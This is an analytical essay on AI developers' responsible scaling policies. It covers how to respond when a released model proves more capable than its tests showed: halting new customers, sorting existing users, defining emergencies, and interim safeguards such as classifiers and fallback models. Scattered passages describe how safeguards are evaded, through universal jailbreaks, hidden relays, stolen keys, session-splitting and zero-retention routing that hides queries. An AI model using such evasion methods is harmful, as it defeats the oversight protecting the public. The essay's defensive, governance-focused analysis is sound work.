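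This leaves room for argument about what a test measures. Anthropic's staff sometimes called the score that triggers action a "yellow line" and the dangerous capability itself a "red line". Once a model passes the yellow line, they can no longer rule out that it has reached the red one. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant objected that the 2023 policy made no such distinction for autonomy, because it defined ASL-3 as a 50% success rate on five listed tasks. Another replied that Anthropic had described those tasks as examples and placeholders, which would make the real threshold 50% on tasks of that kind, and a score on the five only evidence of whether a model had reached it. The objector accepted the correction. The distinction is sound, but it also lets a developer explain away an unwelcome result by arguing that the tasks were unrepresentative.

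A controlled experiment could provide stronger evidence. In 2023, Anthropic described an experiment in which people with roughly the skills of real attackers are split into two groups, only one group gets the model, and the groups' results are compared. Such studies are slow. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the results of an extensive biology laboratory trial it had supported were still ambiguous, and that more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A developer that finds a missed capability will therefore usually have to decide what to do before it has the best evidence.

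### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to act when a model's test score reached a set level, while version 2 required it to act unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold. Suppose a released model scores 40% on a test with a 50% pass mark, and a customer then finds agent software that lets it complete tasks the testers thought were beyond it. If the model scores 48% when retested with that software, the 2023 policy requires no action. Under version 2, the customer's result weakens the company's case that the model is safe with its present safeguards. If the company can't repair that case, it has to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

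The second rule also let Anthropic limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was barely below a threshold, until the stronger safeguards were ready. The company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them.

An outsider can check a 50% success rate more easily than a judgement that a model is "unlikely" to reach a threshold. A participant in the same discussion of version 2 quoted a critic from SaferAI, who feared that Anthropic could change its standards as its models improved. Others replied that the original thresholds had never been very precise. Both points are fair. The first policy had one numerical threshold, for autonomy, and Anthropic itself decided whether a test had been too cautious.

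The larger problem is that the company assesses its own model and has a stake in the result. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Under the old policy, crossing the highest thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. But in the same month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while admitting that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

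Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to make it easier for Anthropic to be honest, because it can now describe a high risk without triggering a pause. GovAI also values the reports' transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Discovering more biological ability may change little for a model that already has stronger safeguards as a precaution. A missed capability matters most in fields where the developer was confident enough to leave those safeguards off.

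### How far a sixfold buffer stretches

Anthropic expected the safety buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. To test this, put the level at which the evaluation triggers at 1 on a scale of effective compute, and the level at which danger begins at 6. Training moves a model up the scale, and so does better elicitation. A technique that helps as much as five times the computing power multiplies the model's position by 5. The model stays below the danger line as long as

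position at the last test × growth from further training × gain from elicitation < 6.

The table shows the effect of a fivefold gain on three models. The figures for the second and third are rounded up because each was just under 1 when last tested.

| Position at last test | Further training | Position before the gain | Largest gain it can absorb | Position after a 5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
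| 0.2 | None | 0.2 | 30-fold | 1, where the evaluation triggers |
| 1 | None | 1 | 6-fold | 5, still below danger |
| 1 | 4-fold | 4 | 1.5-fold | 20, more than three times the danger level |

With no further training, a model that was just under the trigger stays below the danger line after the fivefold gain, but a further improvement of only 1.2-fold would take it there. The model that trained for longer ends up far past the line. Anthropic's testing interval allowed this, because a model could grow almost fourfold before its next compute-based test. The separate three-month test might have caught the growth, but only if it was due before release.

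The two cases differ so much because the buffer served two purposes. Anthropic made it larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during tests, and in clause (2d) it relied on the same buffer to cover mistakes in elicitation. If training has already used up a factor of 4, only a factor of 1.5 remains for those mistakes.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave more than a fivefold gain, so assuming a gain of that size is not extreme. A ninefold gain, about what they found for step-by-step prompting, would take even the model with no further training from 1 to 9. Testers now use many of these techniques routinely, so the undiscovered gains may be smaller, though they could add up if someone combined several methods.

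The buffer therefore protects a model well if it was far below the trigger, and somewhat if Anthropic tested it carefully just before release. It does little for a model released late in the testing interval. Without knowing how many models fall into each group, nobody can say whether withdrawal would be unnecessary in most cases. Anthropic's claim was also about "deployment cases", meaning individual uses of a model. Many of those may be harmless even if the model is well past 6, but that depends on what customers use it for, not on the buffer.

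Passing the evaluation shows only that the model is at 1 or above, which could mean 1.1 or 20, so it doesn't show how much of the buffer is left, either. To find out, the developer needs a second, harder test that triggers close to the danger line.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be, although a precise figure remained a goal. Giving up a number that nobody could measure was reasonable, but that number had been the stated reason for expecting few withdrawals. In version 2.2, Anthropic still expected withdrawals to be rare, but now because it would have temporary safeguards to use instead.

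### What Anthropic admitted about its own tests

In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls, one of which concerned the buffer. In one unnamed field, its testers had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than explicitly designing the evaluations to provide a sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

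Two of the other shortfalls were procedural. One was the three-day delay, which Anthropic said gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. The other was that Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. The company thought the new tasks gave a stronger assessment.

The last shortfall was that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (taking the best of several answers). Anthropic said publicly that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. However, the member of its stress-testing team who joined the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation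 was unlikely to take them across.

The employee's version is more informative, and it is the argument in the first row of the table. A model at 0.2 can gain a great deal before it becomes dangerous, but the evidence that this model was at 0.2 came from tests that lacked basic techniques. If those techniques would have multiplied the result by 9, the model was at 1.8, which is below the danger line but past the point at which the evaluation should have triggered. Anthropic recorded the limitations in an internal report, so outsiders could not check how large the margin was. It said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

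### Has a developer ever moved a released model into a higher class?

No developer appears to have publicly moved a released model into a higher risk class because its tests had missed a capability, though this is based on a limited search. The closest cases do not fit that description.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the category covers smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests, which it disclosed in June. The revision applied to a type of risk and did not move any model into a new class.

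*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict in the same Risk Report, after finding that the filters had been off for those chats for 11 months. The company had been wrong about its safeguards rather than about what the models could do.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had decided to add safety measures to a model before releasing it. Making that decision before release is much easier than after, because no customer depends on the model yet and the developer doesn't have to admit that an earlier assessment was wrong.

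The lack of public cases is weak evidence that tests rarely miss anything. New models replace old ones quickly, so a developer may never retest an old one with better methods. A developer might also find a missed capability and add safeguards without announcing the reason. In 2023, Anthropic promised to share its evaluation results promptly with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but to publish them only "where possible".

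## Why stop new customers first, and when do existing ones make it an emergency?

When a released model passes a test for a dangerous ability that it had earlier failed, its developer may not know how far past the danger threshold the model is, which customers could use the newly discovered ability, or whether anyone has tried to. Stopping sales to new customers, the first step in clause (2d), is one of the few useful things the developer can do without those answers.

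A developer can stop taking new customers quickly. It closes its sign-up pages and has its sales staff and cloud partners stop offering the model, while every existing service keeps running. If the alarming result turns out to come from lenient grading, the developer reopens sales and has lost only some revenue. Medical researchers take a similar approach. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how AI developers could respond to dangers that emerge after release, cites three drug companies that paused COVID-19 trials after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was the cause.

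Halting new customers also keeps a later withdrawal from becoming harder, because each new business that builds a product on the model would be harmed if the model were withdrawn. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other services could have come to depend on either by then. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model that is part of many other firms' products.

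Halting new sign-ups may lose sales without protecting anyone, because the customers may go to a competitor whose model is just as dangerous. Anthropic rejected this excuse in 2023. It measured a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI, and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own acceptable.

### How much the halt prevents

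The halt does nothing about a dangerous user who is already a customer. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, gains 5% more each month, and has one user per million who would use it to attempt mass murder. On average, the existing users include one such person, and the 50,000 people who would join in the next month include 0.05. The halt would therefore have to last about 14 months to keep out as many dangerous users as the developer has already let in. A check of existing users with only a 5% chance of finding the dangerous user would do as much good as a month's halt.

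Now suppose news of the ability gets out and makes newcomers 100 times as likely to be malicious. The same 50,000 newcomers would include 5 malicious people, or about one every six days.

| | Malicious users already inside | Malicious newcomers the halt keeps out each month | Chance that at least one malicious person has access during the month, without a halt | The same chance with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
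| Nobody outside knows of the ability | 1 | 0.05 | 65% | 63% |
| The news is out | 1 | 5 | Over 99% | 63% |

(The chances are below 100% because an average of one malicious user per million means that some groups of a million have none and others have two or three.)

The halt therefore matters most once people know about the finding. But a developer that waits for the news to get out before closing sign-ups will probably be too late, because the customer or researcher who discovered the ability may post about it at any moment. Halting sales of a popular model without explanation may also start rumours, but people who hear them won't be able to sign up. Existing users will hear the rumours too, and the halt doesn't affect their access.

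The balance between existing and new users depends on how fast the service is growing and how newcomers differ from the people already there, not on the one-in-a-million figure. If one user in 10,000 were malicious, there would be 100 malicious users already inside and the halt would keep out 5 a month before the news broke, which is the same ratio. At the one-in-a-million rate, if the model doubled its users every month, the halt would keep out one malicious person a month even if nobody outside knew of the ability.

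Nobody has published a real rate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but those bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use from countries it doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a more relevant figure. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some could have served either medicine or weapons, and Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in its published biology cases meant any harm.

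The same investigation suggests that the users of an under-elicited model could be more dangerous than average. A researcher working on bird flu that could spread among mammals used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weak models gave mostly clerical help. But if one of them had been far more capable than its tests showed, someone whose work was blocked on the stronger models would already have been using it. A halt on new customers would have come too late for that user, and only a check of existing uses could have helped.

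### Who counts as a new customer?

Anthropic did not define "new customers" in 2023. The narrowest reading covers only people and companies without a contract or account, which would leave large gaps. For example, a firm that already runs a public chatbot on the model could double its visitors during the halt without Anthropic gaining a customer. The halt is meant to stop more people from reaching the dangerous ability, so a better definition would count any new person and any new kind of access, regardless of who signed the contract.

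Under this definition, the halt includes free accounts, even though someone who pays nothing is not a customer in the usual sense. Free accounts are probably also the easiest way for a malicious newcomer to get access.

A new client of an existing reseller is also a new customer. Anthropic investigated one account that looked like a single user but was a relay, a service that passes on other people's requests. It had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Freezing the number of accounts would not have stopped that relay from adding more customers. An honest reseller can agree to take on no more clients, and Anthropic already required its contracts with distribution partners to bind them to the same or similar safety measures. For a hidden relay, the developer would need an indirect method, such as holding every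 account near its recent level of use and investigating those that suddenly try to exceed it.

New seats at an existing firm are less worrying. An employer usually knows whom it hires, and a company that can't give new staff the software their colleagues use has lost part of a service it already had. The developer could reasonably let a firm add named employees at its normal pace, but it would need to look more closely at a five-person company that asks for 500 seats in the week the news breaks.

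Larger usage limits are easy to overlook because no new person is involved. But more computing time can bring out abilities that don't appear with less, as the UK AI Security Institute found with hacking tasks. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises its hourly prompt limit at its users' request. The higher limit makes software agents practical for the first time, and some users set them to work on political destabilisation and theft of trade secrets. A sensible halt would also freeze usage limits and upgrades from chat to the API and from the API to fine-tuning.

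Finally, a customer who already pays for other Claude models might want to switch to the affected one, and would then be newly exposed to its danger. Cloud companies can block such a switch. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already lists some models as unavailable to customers who have not accepted certain data rules, and blocks their requests, according to AWS's *Data retention*. A developer could ask for the same kind of block on any account that had never used the affected model.

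### Sorting the existing users

After the halt, the developer has to find the dangerous uses among a million mostly harmless ones. It can't read everything, so it needs to decide where to look first.

The developer can start with how the ability was discovered. If careful prompting was enough, anyone with a chat window could do the same. If it took agent software and a very large token budget, the developer can first check API customers with high limits. If it took fine-tuning, only customers with fine-tuning access can reach the ability through the service, so the developer can probably set aside most of the million users immediately. That might leave hundreds of customers, whom a small team could examine one by one.

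Next, the developer needs to know who is behind each account. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, distinguishes verifying an account from the fuller identity checks that banks run on customers. A business account shows which company pays, but often not who types the prompts. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who use an app built on the model are harder to identify than those who pay the developer directly. Developers can lack basic facts even about direct users. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

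Someone other than the verified customer can also be using an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) notes that some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials, which the company finds hard to detect without monitoring traffic. In one case from its misuse investigations, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, while a customer list would have shown only a respectable business.

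Logs of prompts and answers can help with both problems, but Anthropic's 2023 promise to keep them for 30 days did not cover a model wrongly placed at ASL-2. Past alerts from the company's classifier might survive, but the classifier would have been looking for obviously harmful requests. The developer now needs to search for prompts that used a technique nobody knew about at the time.

The gap is smaller today, but it has the same cause. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default when a model crosses certain capability thresholds. As of November 2026, the list has six models, all versions of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data for safety purposes. The rule changed retention only for organisations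 with a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store their conversations. Those organisations can still use older Claude models on the old terms. If one of the older models turned out to belong on the list, Anthropic would again have none of their conversations to search.

Other providers have similar arrangements. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out, according to *Beyond Training*. Google's cloud service has a 90-day tier and a 60-day tier for certain powerful models. If a model has been on sale for six months, even a full 30 days of logs covers only the last sixth of that period.

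An investigator who reads logs one request at a time can also draw the wrong conclusion. Anthropic caught weapons developers who had split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. In another case, a group in Russia building software for attack drones had nine accounts, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work. The AI developer has to link accounts and look for patterns over weeks, which is slow and produces false alarms.

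In the invented example, suppose a detector catches nine in ten malicious users and wrongly flags one harmless account in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 harmless accounts and probably the one malicious one. Checking them at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or a week's work for about a dozen people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see too many false alarms begin to assume every alarm is false. Reviewing accounts in order of potential damage would help, because the team would reach the most dangerous ones while still alert.

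Wrongly blocking people also does harm. Banned users filed 52,000 appeals with Anthropic in the second half of 2025, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. Fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how many bans were mistakes.

### What would make it an emergency?

Anthropic never defined "safety emergency", but its wording in clause (2d) narrows the possible meanings. It wrote of "serious risks", so an emergency can exist before anyone has been hurt. It tied those risks to "existing deployment cases", so a dangerous model does not create an emergency if none of its current uses gives anyone a practical way to use its dangerous capabilities. The response is to add whatever is needed for "responsible continued service", so an emergency must be a situation in which continuing unchanged would be irresponsible.

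Other fields have long acted before harm occurs. Under World Health Organization rules, for example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue for the same approach to AI when there is little time to step in, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. An under-elicited model often meets the last condition. For instance, the developer may see a suspicious conversation about a virus but not what happens in the laboratory.

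Gomez and colleagues built eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten incidents. One criterion requires immediate escalation if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals its weights, or if its developer loses control of it. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They worked less well where harm was spread over many small incidents, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not qualify for an international response. A developer deciding about its own customers should use a lower threshold, since it can act on one account without involving any government.

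Their explanation for such failures is that a trigger works only if someone holds the data it depends on. If a developer declares an emergency only when its logs contain evidence of misuse, a customer whose use it doesn't log can never cause one. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the developer therefore has to count being unable to see what people are doing as one reason to declare an emergency.

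O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a trigger for biological weapons. The developer would act on evidence that someone had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by methods that would also work for a dangerous one. They also suggest grading incidents as critical, high, medium or low. Combining these ideas with Anthropic's wording gives a workable test for each use of an under-elicited model:

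| Level | What the developer knows about the use | Is it a safety emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Someone has used the ability, or tried to, in a way that could lead to catastrophic harm | Yes, and that user loses access at once |
| High | Users can reach the ability, and the developer can't identify them or can't see what they do | Yes |
| Medium | Users can reach the ability, but the developer knows who they are and can review their activity | No, though it should review that activity promptly |
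| Low | Users can't reach the ability with the access they have | No |

"The ability" here means one that could contribute to harm on the catastrophic scale Anthropic set out. Passing the original evaluation doesn't establish that the model has it. If a second, harder test shows that the model is well short of the danger threshold, the high level would not apply. Until the developer runs that test, it would be safer to assume that the model has the ability.

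Under this test, almost every public chatbot built on the model would start as an emergency if prompting alone brings out the ability. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation that it would rarely have to withdraw a model. A company that must often declare emergencies may also start to find reasons not to. This objection would be decisive if an emergency always meant switching the model off, but clause (2d) requires only the minimum safeguards that allow service to continue, and a new filter may be enough for most chatbots. The developer can also limit the emergency to one type of use, such as anonymous chat.

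The time available should determine how drastic the response is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) ranks dangers by how urgent they are and by how widespread and reversible their effects would be. For urgent dangers with widespread, hard-to-reverse effects, it recommends assessing the risk before release and being prepared to intervene afterwards. The pre-release assessment has already failed for an under-elicited model, meaning one whose tests did not bring out its full capabilities.

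Growing and spreading a pathogen would probably take months, so a developer may have weeks to build a filter. A computer attack leaves far less time. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, criminals using Claude stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first entering its systems. If safeguards can't be ready before the harm could occur, the developer has to restrict access while it works on them, as the 2023 policy described for an "extreme safety emergency".

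### Who should have the authority to decide?

The people with the most authority in a company may be asleep when the problem appears, or may have the most to lose from acting on it. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary model that starts hijacking other users' requests between one and two in the morning. An automatic limit on bad responses cuts off all but a few essential users. By five o'clock the security team has identified a hack as the cause, and its leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, as a written plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance who has the authority to do what, but they don't recommend a particular division.

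They also describe a practice from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Amazon adapted the idea to let customer-service staff take a faulty product off sale. A halt on new customers suits this approach well because it is easy to undo and harms nobody who already depends on the model. A safety or security lead on duty could order it alone, and senior managers could review the decision the next day.

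Declaring an emergency is more disruptive than halting new customers and requires more judgement, so the decision should belong to someone senior who is not responsible for sales. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would be a natural choice. The officer would need a deputy for nights and holidays, and the chief executive should not be able to cancel the declaration alone. Even the officer may be too slow when an account shows clear signs of an attempted attack, so the staff who find the evidence need permission to block the account themselves.

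Ending the halt or the emergency should be harder than starting it, because ending it too soon can lead to deaths, while waiting another week costs money. The drug trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe worked this way. A company or its independent safety board could pause a trial, but the board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. The process could be cumbersome, since one company needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue a trial. A developer could give its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust a similar role, perhaps with outside experts to examine the evidence.

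Some developers have not planned the basic steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework 10% for its escalation procedures because the framework mentioned senior decision-makers throughout but did not set out how an incident would reach them.

### Four customers

Suppose a developer has found that careful prompting, without fine-tuning, can get its released model to give serious help with a biological weapon. The developer has halted new sales and is reviewing its existing customers.

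A hospital uses the model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. Staff log in by name, the software supplies the instructions, and the only output is a letter in a fixed format. Hardly anyone could get advice about pathogens through that tool, so the use is low risk and not an emergency. Interrupting it might harm patients, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting such safety-critical customers first if their service is likely to fail. The main weakness is that someone could steal the hospital's API key, which may give access to the whole model without the hospital's fixed instructions, depending on how the developer has set it up. The developer should have the hospital replace the key and watch for requests that don't look like discharge letters. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company decides to disconnect even its trusted customers, because attackers could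 break into their accounts and continue their attack.

A reseller sells access to several thousand people whose names the developer doesn't know. They can type whatever they like, so the use is at the high level and is an emergency. The reseller could change that by telling the developer who its clients are and what they ask, so the developer could sort them as it sorts its own users. If the reseller refuses or doesn't know, the developer has no basis for treating its clients as safe. Some of Anthropic's real cases were similar. On the relay with a dozen customers, one client drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and the company's filters did not block it. Although the research aimed to weaken a virus, the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

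Banning a reseller may not end the problem. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a different platform, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A halt on new accounts would have made that return harder. The invented example leaves out this benefit because it counts only people who have never been customers.

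A drug company fine-tunes the model on its own laboratory data. The developer knows the company well and has no reason to suspect it, but fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, sometimes by accident, and biology data might improve the skill that caused the alarm. In 2023, Anthropic required ASL-2 services with automated fine-tuning to filter the training data and test whether the resulting models still refused harmful requests, so some records should exist. The use is at the medium level if the company's version is available only to named scientists and the developer can review their work. It becomes an emergency if the company has put its version into a product that strangers can use, or if the developer can't see what the training changed. The developer would also have good reason to pause new fine-tuning for everyone until it knew how much more capable training could make the model.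 Anthropic thought in 2023 that a model with dangerous knowledge might never withstand an expert attack if customers could fine-tune it without supervision.

A bank has a zero-retention agreement, so the developer knows the customer but can't review its past conversations. The lack of records isn't evidence that the use was harmless, since the platform for life scientists had sent its traffic through a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. If only the bank's employees can reach the model, and the bank keeps its own records and agrees to search them, the developer can treat the use as medium. If the bank offers the model through a chat window on its public website, the use is high until the developer has some way of seeing what visitors do.

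The developer could have the bank's conversations monitored without taking the bank's data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a system that Anthropic opened for public testing in November. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's staff can't read them, and automated monitoring searches them for patterns across many requests. When it finds something, it sends the customer's security team a case file that contains neither prompts nor answers. The developer could therefore require monitoring from that day on as a condition of continued access. But the system can't recover what the bank's users asked in the months before, and the bank's own staff, who may know nothing about pathogens, would have to recognise a dangerous conversation.

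## What safeguards are enough to keep the service running?

A developer that runs its own model has many options between leaving it alone and switching it off, which O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections and sort into five kinds. The promise in clause (2d) was only for the "minimum" needed for responsible service, so the choice depends on what each correction can stop and how much it burdens the people who rely on the model.

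### Five kinds of correction

| Kind | Examples | Threat it suits | Cost to customers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking named accounts, or allowing only approved ones | Misuse by people the developer can identify | None for others if it blocks a few accounts, severe if it admits only a few | Minutes, if the list exists |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, users or connected applications | Harm that needs volume, such as automated hacking | Heavy users slow down or stop | Hours |
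| Limits on features | Filters, shorter memory, no fine-tuning, less autonomy | Dangerous help on one subject or through one tool | Some harmless requests fail | Hours to remove a feature, weeks to build a new filter |
| Limits on uses | Bans on high-stakes uses, narrower versions of the model, no web browsing | Harm that arises only in certain settings | Some products have to close or change | A day to announce, longer to enforce |
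| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting its power, destroying it | A danger the developer can't isolate | Every product built on the model may break | Minutes, once someone decides |

O'Brien and colleagues don't give speeds, so the last column is an estimate based on the work each step involves.

A cap on use does more against hacking than against biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack took at least 30 million tokens, so a cap of 5 million tokens a day per account would stretch it over at least six days and give the developer time to notice it. An attacker with six accounts could still finish in one day. Useful advice about a pathogen might fit in a few answers, so no tolerable cap would prevent someone from getting it.

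Different kinds of safeguards work best in combination. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues would let only safety-critical customers keep using the model and move everyone else to the previous generation until the developer had a fix. They distinguish containment, which limits the damage (by closing the user's account, for example), from remediation, which deals with the cause. Remediation might mean training the model to refuse, but they point out that this steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. A jailbreak or further fine-tuning could therefore bring those answers back.

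### Published weights

None of these corrections works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them needs no account, so the developer has nothing to block or cap. They can also delete any filter that came with the model, and they will still have a working copy after the developer shuts down its servers. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer could ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to filter the copies they host. That would stop some casual users but nobody who already had the weights.

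In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that safeguards might not withstand expert attack if the model's weights were public. Developers of open models should therefore look for missed capabilities before release, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make it.

Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards on another. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which people use a leaked model to invent attacks on a stronger model's filters, and the stronger model's developer can't patch the filters fast enough.

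### Anthropic's interim measures

Version 2.2 was more specific than clause (2d) about temporary safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't apply immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to be faster or simpler to apply than the full standard but provide "the same level of assurance". For a model already in use, Anthropic's examples were blocking responses, using a less capable model for a particular subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive.

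Blocking every request on a subject is the easiest safeguard to understand, because the developer doesn't have to work out which requests are dangerous. It is also the hardest on customers, since a medical student gets the same refusal as a terrorist.

Anthropic already uses the second method on its Claude Fable models, the first of which it released in June 2026. When a filter flags a request, an older model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back. Businesses that use the API have to set up this switch themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. A developer that introduced such a filter overnight could therefore break some customers' products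 even with a substitute ready. The filters also check files and web pages that the model reads, so a harmless question may fail because of something in an attached document.

The fallback model has its own weaknesses. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. That may be acceptable if the fallback model lacks the dangerous ability. But if the tests missed that ability in the stronger model, they may also have missed it in the fallback model, so the developer needs to retest the fallback model with whatever technique exposed the problem.

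More sensitive monitoring disturbs customers least, but it may come too late. In 2025, Anthropic ran some monitors after conversations had taken place. These could be more accurate than real-time filters, but they couldn't stop an answer from reaching the user. Such monitoring may be enough to interrupt a hacking campaign that lasts for days. It is a poor defence against a single answer that tells someone how to make a pathogen more infectious.

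Anthropic committed to withdrawing the model if no interim measure reduced the risk enough, and replacing it with one below the capability threshold. The original could return once it met the ASL-3 deployment standard.

Replacing the model is less disruptive than switching it off, but a business may have spent months adjusting its prompts and checks to one model's behavior. A less capable model might also fail at the work the customer bought the original for. And the developer may have no safe replacement. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a model that hijacks other users' requests, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether those models could do the same.

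### Classifiers as a quick addition

The filters in these examples are classifiers, which a developer can add without retraining the main model. That makes them the most practical way to keep a service open while limiting one dangerous ability.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company builds its classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three types: prohibited, clearly fine, and relevant to the threat but possibly legitimate. They then generate artificial requests and answers of each type, so they don't have to wait for examples from real attackers. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on these examples to tell the types apart.

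When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifier within days to weeks. A language model writes many variations on the attack, and retraining on them makes the classifier much better at stopping similar attacks and somewhat better at stopping different ones.

Filtering a new subject takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks spent rewriting the biology classifier's constitution in detail, consulting experts and retraining, even though the company had already filtered biology for over a year. The classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 to stop just one reported technique took about two weeks.

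How quickly a developer can respond to a missed capability depends on the subject. If an older model turns out to give dangerous information about viruses, the developer may be able to put an existing biology classifier in front of it within days. If the ability is in a field that nobody had thought to filter, the developer has to decide what counts as harmful before it can train a classifier. That takes weeks, and in the meantime the developer may have to block the whole subject or withdraw the model.

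### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and some outside experts had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

At first, the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with a project, because its expert advisers thought an attacker would need repeated assistance over a long period. Anthropic did not aim to block single, easily found facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards on question after question.

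Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower checks. It monitored past conversations, paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It could also exempt vetted organisations from some of the filters.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Examples in its announcement include requiring two people to authorise access and allowing only approved software on staff computers. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which helps because the files are so large. If a model took up 2 terabytes and an intruder could send out only 10 megabytes a second, copying it would take more than two days, and the unusual traffic might raise an alarm in that time.

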